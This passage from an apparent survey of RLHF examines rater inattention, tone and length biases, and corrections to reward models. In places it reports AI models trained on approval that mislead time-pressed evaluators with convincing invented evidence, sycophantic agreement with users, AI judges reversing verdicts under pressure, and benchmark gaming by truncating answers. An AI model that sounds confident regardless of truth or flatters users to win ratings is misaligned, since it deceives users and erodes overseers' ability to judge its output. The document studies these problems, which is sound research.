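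Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), and de Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But two raters who both judge by tone will agree with each other even when they are wrong. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly and went back and forth between the answers more often. A long reading time may therefore mean that the answers were hard to compare, rather than that the rater was careful.

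Revealing text with a mouse takes effort, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, so raters may skip less on an ordinary page.

### Do raters remember what they chose?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a trick from psychology to test how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the choices, a page showed one answer on its own and asked why it was better. Six of those pages showed the answer the rater had selected, and four showed the other answer under a heading that said the rater had selected it.

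Raters pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

Not all of the 91% of cases without an objection show that the rater was fooled. In 21% of the 200 cases, the rater's explanation drew on the swapped answer, as if she had chosen it. In 34.5%, it drew on the answer she really chose, so she still remembered something about it. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to tell. Nine raters who never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire, so they may have noticed it and said nothing.

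The swap also affected only the page that asked for an explanation, not the recorded choice. A rater can choose well and soon forget the details, so the experiment gives more reason to distrust raters' explanations than their choices.

Wu separately trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after reversing a random share of the choices. The table shows how much less often the smaller of two models then picked the preferred answer in unaltered test pairs.

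| Choices reversed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average score difference between the two answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the choices were wrong for the smaller model and when 33% were wrong for the larger one.

The logit formula explains why accuracy holds up. If raters prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the choices is reversed at random, the answer wins in the data with probability

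$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, the answer wins 68% of the time instead of 80%. The score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the preferred answer still scores higher. Random mistakes therefore act much like a smaller scale parameter.

Non-random mistakes can do more damage. When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, the reward models lost nearly everything they had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact.

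Some evidence suggests that real raters' inconsistency isn't random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it leaned in a particular direction in two datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. That doesn't prove the new verdicts are better, since leaving people out can also remove a point of view, as it does when economists delete respondents who seem irrational.

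### How tone can decide a rating

Raters can judge tone much more quickly than accuracy, and relying on it probably leads to mistakes that favor confident answers. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, a rater who relies on tone will do better than chance, and may never learn which choices were wrong.

Suppose each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, one is confident and the other hesitant, and the confident answer is right in 70% of pairs. A rater checks 30% of the pairs properly and picks the confident answer in the rest. The rater picks the right answer 79% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) but the confident answer 91% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7).

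His mistakes affect 21% of the data, and they all occur in pairs where the confident answer is wrong. The wrong answer wins 70% of those pairs, which are the ones a reward model needs to learn that accuracy matters more than tone. If the mistakes were spread randomly, the right answer would still win 79% of the time in every kind of pair.

### Do raters miss errors in confident answers?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how raters judge facts. They asked five AI models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

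| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They also missed most of the errors in the answers written without a special instruction.

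The researchers' figures are imprecise. Their sample had about 60 answers for each of five kinds of instruction, and the figures leave out refusals. Refusals were common among the cautious answers, so probably fewer than 50 of those remained, and 12.5% is only about six wrong answers. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers was 17 percentage points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a standard error of roughly 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

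The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and their errors may have been easier to spot. A cleaner test would be to put the same false claim in two answers that differ only in whether they introduce it with "certainly" or "I think".

Other results from the same study support the idea that checking is the hard part. Crowdworkers were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. They typically earned just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. They agreed much more about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is full agreement) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

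A bad overall impression also seems to affect how raters judge facts. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that an AI model had written for a different request. They told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers. An irrelevant answer can still be true.

When a separate group of crowdworkers scored answers for overall quality, refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. These crowdworkers may have cared less about facts or may not have noticed the errors.

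### Do raters dislike hedging?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for confident phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "perhaps" in four datasets of paired answers, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

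In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with confident phrases. They preferred plain answers to those with confident phrases by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters dislike expressed uncertainty but don't favour added certainty.

The quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Answers that an AI model wrote in a cautious tone scored lowest, while an assertive tone raised scores only slightly. However, the cautious answers may have scored low largely because 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the ordinary answers.

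Neither result shows that raters dislike hedging itself. AI models may hedge more often when their answers are wrong, in which case a rater who checked every fact would also reject hedged answers more often. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine AI models, 53% of answers to multiple-choice questions were correct when the models expressed certainty, compared with 32% when they hedged.

### When tone is a good guide

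Those two percentages allow an estimate of how useful tone would be. If one paired confident and hedged answers at random and kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, the confident answer would be correct about 71% of the time. That is probably too high for two answers to the same question, because some of the difference between the percentages comes from models hedging on harder questions.

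Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which people relied on tone. Players saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with an answer from an imaginary AI assistant. They could rely on the answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look it up later for no points. Each version of the game had 25 players.

In one version, the confident answers were always right and the hedged ones always wrong, so it was reasonable to rely on tone. Players made the right decision 97% of the time, although few would have known the capitals themselves.

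In another version, a third of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Players relied on 81% of the confident answers, including 73% of the wrong ones, which Zhou and colleagues call overreliance. But relying on every confident answer would have earned an average of a third of a point per answer, and looking them up would have earned nothing. Players who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong should, if anything, have relied on more of them.

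The early mistakes still hurt these players in the last 30 rounds, when tone was reliable again. They made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players whose assistant had started out too hesitant.

Players treated plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" almost like expressions of certainty. When the game hid the answers and showed only the opening words, players relied on plain and confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%. An AI model can therefore sound sure without claiming certainty if it leaves out hedges.

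Relying on tone makes more sense for these players than for raters. A player who trusts a wrong answer loses one point, but a rater's mistake goes into the data used to train an AI model. If the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right, its tone no longer helps anyone judge its answers.

### What training does to tone

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model trained on the four datasets. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the logit formula, the 5.89 difference between plain and hedged openings means the plain version would be preferred to the hedged one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters showed. But the test used fragments such as "I think it's" without an answer, unlike the texts the reward model learned from.

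They also found that the versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 trained on human feedback used more confident phrases than hedges, while earlier versions of the same models used more hedges. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality, but those models also differed from Llama 2 in many other ways.

This shift does not always happen. Lamparth and colleagues saw no rise in confidence when they trained without a length penalty. Most of the evidence that human feedback raises confidence comes from models released by 2023, so it may not describe current systems well.

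*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the more worrying result that people missed more of a model's errors after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward that reflects people's ratings. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so someone reading 250 words a minute would have read about a fifth of one in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

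The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong answers. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

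The models hardly improved at the tasks. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they did not try less hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds instead of 540). Training also changed more than tone, since the trained model's wrong answers about the passages had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

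However, these results may not reflect ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

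The critics don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment still suggests that people short of time approve many wrong answers, since its participants approved 30% to 47% of them even before this training. But the experiment is weak evidence that normal training makes the problem worse.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement is another surface cue, because people can see at once whether an answer agrees with them. It is sometimes a good guide, since an expert is right to prefer an answer that matches what she knows, but she may also prefer one that repeats her mistake. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, Sharma and others (2023) found that training AI models to satisfy human preferences can lead them to give up truthfulness to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy.

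Every rater sees the same confident tone, but an answer that agrees with one rater may contradict another. Raters' preferences for agreement can therefore partly cancel out if their opinions never appear in the requests. If requests include the user's opinion, a reward model can learn a general rule that answers should agree with it.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may not remove this problem. Wu asked AI models to compare two answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. This reversed 91% of the typical model's choices. Most of the models had easily detected when Wu calmly misreported their choice, so they had not lost track of what they chose. Automated rating usually involves no such pressure, but an AI judge could face something similar when the conversation it rates includes a user's opinion.

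## Removing the effect of length and style from reward models

If a reward model favours long answers, the AI model trained with it learns to write longer ones. Developers try to prevent this by adjusting the statistical model of the comparisons, the data, or the reward model. Most of these corrections target length, because a computer can measure it exactly.

### Predicting choices at equal length

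AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The test's designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers. But without a correction, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier.

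Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct the score by adding length to the logit model as an attribute. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on request $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

$$z = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The difference in $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the term with $\gamma_x$ lets this advantage vary with the difficulty of the request. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less effect as the difference in length grows.

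The researchers fit this model to the judge's choices, set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all requests. This estimates how often the language model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long.

Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.2 and a length weight of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving difficulty aside, $z$ is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.41, so the model wins 60% of the time. Without the length term, $z$ is −0.2 and the model wins 45% of the time.

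To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told AI models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how the win rate changed between the two instructions.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
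| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the other two models, the gap shrank by only two or three percentage points, although it became smaller relative to their win rates. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that has to be concise may leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length the researchers requested.

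The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07. The AI judge's ranking moved closer to that of Arena voters, but those voters also tend to choose longer answers, so length may still affect both rankings.

The same regression can include other features, such as the number of lists. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Does Style Matter?* (2024), in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate style from substance in Chatbot Arena's votes.

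Regression can separate quality from length only if the two vary somewhat independently. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The short answers then always lose, so the regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. With this trick, the length correction raised the score of some GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the inflated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

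### Balancing the comparisons

Developers can also change the data before they train a reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, whose reward model learned from 221,866 comparisons. The developers grouped pairs of answers into buckets by their difference in length. Within each bucket, they equalised the numbers of pairs in which raters had preferred the longer answer and the shorter one. Narrower buckets remove more of the relationship between length and choice.

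The larger ChatGLM model's answers still grew from 306 to 380 tokens during reinforcement learning with this reward model, while the smaller model's shrank from 255 to 237. The reward models agreed with carefully checked human choices 65% and 59% of the time. Hou and colleagues report no comparison with an unbalanced reward model, so these figures don't show how balancing affected length or accuracy.

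Balancing can also create a bias that the raters never had. Suppose again that the longer answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. The raters don't care about length and pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, they choose the longer answer in 660 and the shorter one in 340. To balance the data, a developer randomly keeps 340 of the 660 pairs in which the raters chose the longer answer.

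| More accurate answer | Raters chose | Pairs before balancing | Pairs after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 630 | 325 |
| Longer | Shorter | 70 | 70 |
| Shorter | Longer | 30 | 15 |
| Shorter | Shorter | 270 | 270 |

In the balanced data, the more accurate answer wins 82% of the time when it is longer and 95% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model that can detect accuracy would therefore learn to predict that raters favour shorter answers. Given two equally accurate answers, it would assign the shorter one a 66% probability of winning.

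Balancing works better for the rater described earlier who picks the more accurate answer all morning and the longer one all afternoon. It raises the share of his choices that match accuracy from 85% to 91% and lowers the share that match length from 85% to 50%, but the developer has to discard 70% of the pairs. Without knowing which answers were more accurate, a developer can't tell which kind of rater produced the data.

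### Adding comparisons

Lamparth and colleagues describe a method from Liu and others (2025) that adds comparisons instead of removing them. It pairs an answer to one request with an answer written for a different request, and labels the off-topic answer as the loser. Since an off-topic answer can be long, short, plain or heavily formatted, the reward model learns that these features don't guarantee that an answer is preferred.

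The method is mathematically guaranteed to remove the influence of such features, but the guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that off-topic answers always lose. The new pairs also contain little information about the harder choice between two relevant answers, one concise and one padded.

To remove a bias toward formatting, developers can add training pairs that differ only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues used about 500 extra comparisons to teach a reward model to favour bold text. A similar number of pairs in which the bold version wins half the time might teach it to be indifferent. Developers can't make such pairs for length, because extra words also change the content by adding information, repetition or errors.

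### Separate scores for quality and length

The simplest way to change the reward itself is to subtract a fixed amount for each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both use the same features of the text, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices. During training, the developers also minimise

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

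where $r^Q$ is the quality score, $r^L$ the length score, $L$ the number of tokens and $\rho$ the correlation within a batch of answers. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. The developers then discard the length score and train the AI model on the quality score alone.

Chen and colleagues plotted the trained models' scores against the average length of their answers, so that a method could not look better just by producing longer text. At similar lengths, the two-output reward model led to better answers than a length penalty did. They also tried to control length with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original AI model, but although this kept the answers short, the answers won less often.

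Correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the ordinary reward model's scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. With a curve like this, a fixed penalty per token can correct too little at some lengths and too much at others. For example, if length adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of half a point per 100 tokens leaves a 100-token answer's score half a point too high and a 400-token answer's score one point too low.

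Zhao and colleagues therefore fit the curve before removing it:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the preference for length.
2. They train a small neural network to predict the reward model's score from nothing but the length of the answer.
3. They continue training the reward model to predict human choices, but penalise any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight training steps at a time, so that the curve stays up to date.

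They compared this method with the alternatives on Anthropic's public comparisons, using reward models based on the openly available language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table's fifth column estimates how often each reward model picks the longer answer, based on this share and the reported accuracies.

| Base model and correction | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Picks the longer answer |
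|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Qwen, two outputs | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma, none | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| Gemma, two outputs | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

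The ordinary reward models picked the longer answer more often than the raters did. The fitted curve removed this excess with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Reward models trained with the curve still picked the longer answer slightly more than half the time. The Qwen models did so about as often as the raters, and the Gemma models a little less often.

Zhao and colleagues then had each reward model choose the better answer in 8,000 pairs and trained AI models directly on these choices. The fitted curve shortened the average answer from 254 tokens to 174 for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma. The two-output method shortened it to 244 for Qwen and 214 for Gemma.

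The shorter answers also did better when GPT-4 judged them. Qwen trained with the fitted curve beat its untrained version 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% when trained with the ordinary reward model. For Gemma, the figures were 61.6% and 59.8%. These win rates are not corrected for length, so any bias GPT-4 has towards long answers would have reduced the fitted curve's advantage. Zhao and colleagues also found improvements in instruction-following and two-turn conversations, but did not test whether the answers became more confident or less accurate.

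### How much of the effect should go?

Good answers are often longer because they cover more of what the user needs, so removing everything that length predicts also removes part of the reward for quality. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation between length and human preference should be zero, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for a long answer.

The careful rater in the section on length cares only about accuracy, but the estimated weight on being longer was still 0.85. A rater who ignores accuracy and likes length can have the same estimated weight. Removing this weight corrects a shortcut if the rater likes length, but removes an indirect measure of accuracy if the rater is careful. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much of the weight to remove.

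Lamparth and colleagues use the term "overcorrection" for cases where removing a bias makes the trained model's answers worse without strengthening another bias. They attribute it either to subtracting too much for an irrelevant feature or to correcting for a feature that carries useful information. A smaller correction solves the first problem but generally not the second. They suggest training with several strengths of correction and checking how the quality of the answers changes, which requires a measure of quality that doesn't itself reward length.

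Researchers can get some of the missing information by deliberately changing the length of answers, as Yang and colleagues did with legal answers. But even from that estimate, researchers can't tell how much of the effect of length to remove, because the longer versions may also have made more useful points.

The choice of data used to measure the bias can also cause overcorrection. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the average reward at each length from answers of similar length, then subtract it from each answer's reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. It reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all requests.

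In training, however, an AI model chooses between answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request in the AlpacaEval data, four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of those four the preference was stronger than the original correlation had been. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer answers. When the researchers used the corrected reward models to select the best of several answers, the share of correct mathematics answers fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two others.

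The pooled correlation can mislead because it mixes answers to different requests. When difficult requests lead to long answers, pooling hides a preference for longer answers to the same request if those long answers all get low scores, or exaggerates it if they all get high scores.

### When one cue replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues also warn that removing one cue can strengthen the influence of another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every 100 words and 0.4 points for a confident tone. A hedged answer of 60 words and a confident answer of 20 words then both score 0.6. Before training, the AI model writes each half the time.

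With the original reward, this doesn't change, because the points for length cancel out the points for confidence. If the developer removes the points for length, the hedged answer scores 0 and the confident one 0.4. With the same training penalty as in the earlier example ($\beta = 0.1$), the model then writes the confident answer 98% of the time.

In the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues used a public reward model to train Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and repeated the training four times for each penalty. The table shows the model's behaviour without a penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

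| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so the shorter answers did not indicate a loss of general knowledge. However, the model had become worse at answering without a list of options. The penalty probably caused the changes in both confidence and factual accuracy, since neither occurred without it.

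It is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The model may also have answered worse because the penalty discouraged it from working through a question before answering. The experiment used one small AI model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could differ considerably with other models.

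A length penalty could in principle encourage flattery as well. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight AI models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and post. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user.

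The usual tests of reward models would miss such changes, because they use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can always tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the AI model being trained. A model that already hedges a lot has more room to become overconfident than one that rarely hedges.

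Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different AI models with the corrected reward, or using it to select among the models' answers, and then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Five made answers worse in at least one setting, including two in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. The papers on another twelve reported better answers after training but did not track whether other biases had grown.

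### What a designed comparison of texts would require

Choice experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers design them to keep the attributes nearly uncorrelated. In a bus survey, for example, the estimated weight of travel time then needs no correction for fares. Developers working with AI answers have to separate the effects of different features afterwards.

A researcher designing comparisons of texts in the same way would have to choose the features in advance and write answers that combine them. Varying length, useful detail, accuracy, formatting and tone at two levels each would take 32 versions of every answer. A standard design can estimate the five separate effects from eight versions, but only if the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others. That is unlikely for text, because extra length is worth more when it contains useful detail.

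Some combinations of attributes are also impossible. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. It can't contain many bullet points or headings either. Useful detail also takes up space. A researcher can compare a detailed answer with a padded one of the same length, but can't fit all the detail into a single sentence. Bus surveys have some impossible combinations too, but a researcher can pair any fare with any travel time without changing the bus's other attributes.

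An AI model that rewrites an answer may also change its tone, so experts would have to check every version, as in the padding experiment proposed earlier. This checking is expensive, so it is more practical to use a small sample of designed comparisons to measure the effect of length than to replace hundreds of thousands of ordinary comparisons with designed ones.

The requests also need to vary in how long an answer they call for. A reminder to take an umbrella should be short, while instructions for appealing a court decision may need several pages. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the right length is unclear for many requests, and recommends stating a limit in the request. If a user asks for at most 100 words, a 300-word answer fails a requirement that the rater can check. Length is then a listed attribute, like the bus fare in a survey about travel choices.

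Even a perfect design makes features uncorrelated only in the answers that raters see. An AI model trained on the resulting reward can produce combinations of features that were rare or missing in the survey, such as very short answers with absolute confidence. Developers would therefore need to collect new designed comparisons from the trained model and check whether the same feature weights still predict raters' choices.

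## Modelling attention before data sources are combined

Developers can remove the effect of length from a reward model without knowing why raters chose longer answers. Some researchers instead try to model how much attention raters paid. Modelling attention matters more when data from several groups or sources are combined, because the choices of people who want the same things can yield different weights if some of them paid less attention.

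### Attention as a cost

Simon attributed shortcuts to people's limited time and computing power. The theory of rational inattention, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims, assumes that people choose how to allocate their attention. A person starts with a rough idea of which option is better and can learn more, but each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$. She stops when learning more would no longer improve her choice enough to justify the effort.

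Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that such a person's choices follow a version of the logit model. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the formula for two options:

$$\ln\frac{P(1)}{P(0)} = \alpha + \frac{u_1-u_0}{\kappa}$$

Here $u_1-u_0$ is the true difference in value between the options, and $\alpha$ reflects how often she picks option 1 overall, whatever she learns about a particular pair.

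Suppose one answer is worth 2 points more than another and $\alpha$ is zero. If information is easy to get ($\kappa = 1$), she picks the better answer 88% of the time. If it is hard to get ($\kappa = 4$), she picks it 62% of the time, although the difference in value is the same.

Her habits also matter more when information takes more effort to get. Suppose she picks the longer answer 70% of the time overall, so $\alpha$ is about 0.85 in favour of the longer one. When the longer answer is worse by 2 points, she still picks it 59% of the time if $\kappa$ is 4, but only 24% if $\kappa$ is 1.

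The same reasoning applies to separate attributes, which Cameron and DeShazo studied in 2010. If a price takes a second to read and a health risk takes a minute, a hurried respondent may weigh the price fully and the risk hardly at all.

### Similar answers or hidden differences

Xing applies this idea to people who rate AI answers. The model assumes that each answer has a deliberative reward, the value a rater would give it after working through everything relevant. The log odds of choosing one answer over another in comparison $z$ are

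$$\ell_z = \eta_z + \beta_z\,\Delta_z$$

where $\Delta_z$ is the difference in deliberative reward, $\beta_z$ is the rater's attention, and $\eta_z$ is a default, such as a liking for the answer on the left or the one with headings. Attention works like the scale parameter from the first section, except that it can change from one comparison to the next. Xing offers the formula as a simplification that rational inattention motivates, not as a result that follows strictly from the theory.

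If 62% of raters prefer an answer, the log odds are about 0.5. The table shows three ways to get there.

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Difference in deliberative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are similar and raters look closely | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The preferred answer is much better, but this is hard to see | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| The preferred answer is worse but looks better | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

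An ordinary reward model always uses the explanation in the top row. Xing proves that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model can separate the three explanations, because all three predict exactly the same choices.

Even when there is no default and the level of attention is known, inattention makes ratings much less informative. Suppose the difference in deliberative reward is 2 points, and a developer wants to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's formula implies that the developer needs at least 82 ratings when attention is 0.1, and roughly four times as many, at least 325, when attention is halved to 0.05.

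Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. The table uses one of the values for which Xing reports a wrong ranking.

| Pair | Difference in deliberative reward | Attention | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
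| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B's easy win over C raises its score above that of A, the better answer, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

In Dong and colleagues' example in the first section, no set of scores could fit the choices because the raters disagreed, whereas here the raters could all have the same values. A more detailed reward model may not help in either case. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce the error from treating different answers as identical, but can also expose more comparisons that no single score per answer can fit.

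### Looking for inattention in real choices

Under a single set of scores, A's advantage over C must equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. In Xing's example, the log odds for those two steps are 0.4 and 2, which add up to 2.4, but the log odds for A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 AI models. Excluding ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

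About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds did not fit any set of scores. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the excess is probably real but small. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it enough that chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.06).

As Xing acknowledges, the votes also mix different people and different requests, and either could cause the same inconsistency. Consistent votes would not show that raters had paid attention. If everyone gives longer answers the same bonus, the bonus becomes part of each answer's score, so the test can miss the bias that developers worry about most.

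Xing also analysed an experiment by Tavares and others (2017), in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so the true difference was known. The effect of a given difference on choices varied by a factor of six from person to person. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

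Xing concludes that response times could help distinguish answers that are similar from answers whose differences are hidden, because a single choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference. But the experiment varied the size of the difference, not how well hidden it was. A rater who misses a false claim in a fluent answer may decide quickly and confidently. A better test would vary how well the same error is hidden in otherwise identical answers, and check whether response times reveal which errors raters overlooked.

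### Discounting choices that look biased

Raters' choices alone don't reveal how much attention they paid, so Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in a second opinion. They assume that people have true preferences which mental shortcuts can hide, and they use an AI judge to find the affected choices:

1. The judge reads the request and both answers and estimates the probability $D_i$ that choice $i$ reflects a cognitive bias.
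2. A formula turns this probability into a value of $\beta$ for that choice.
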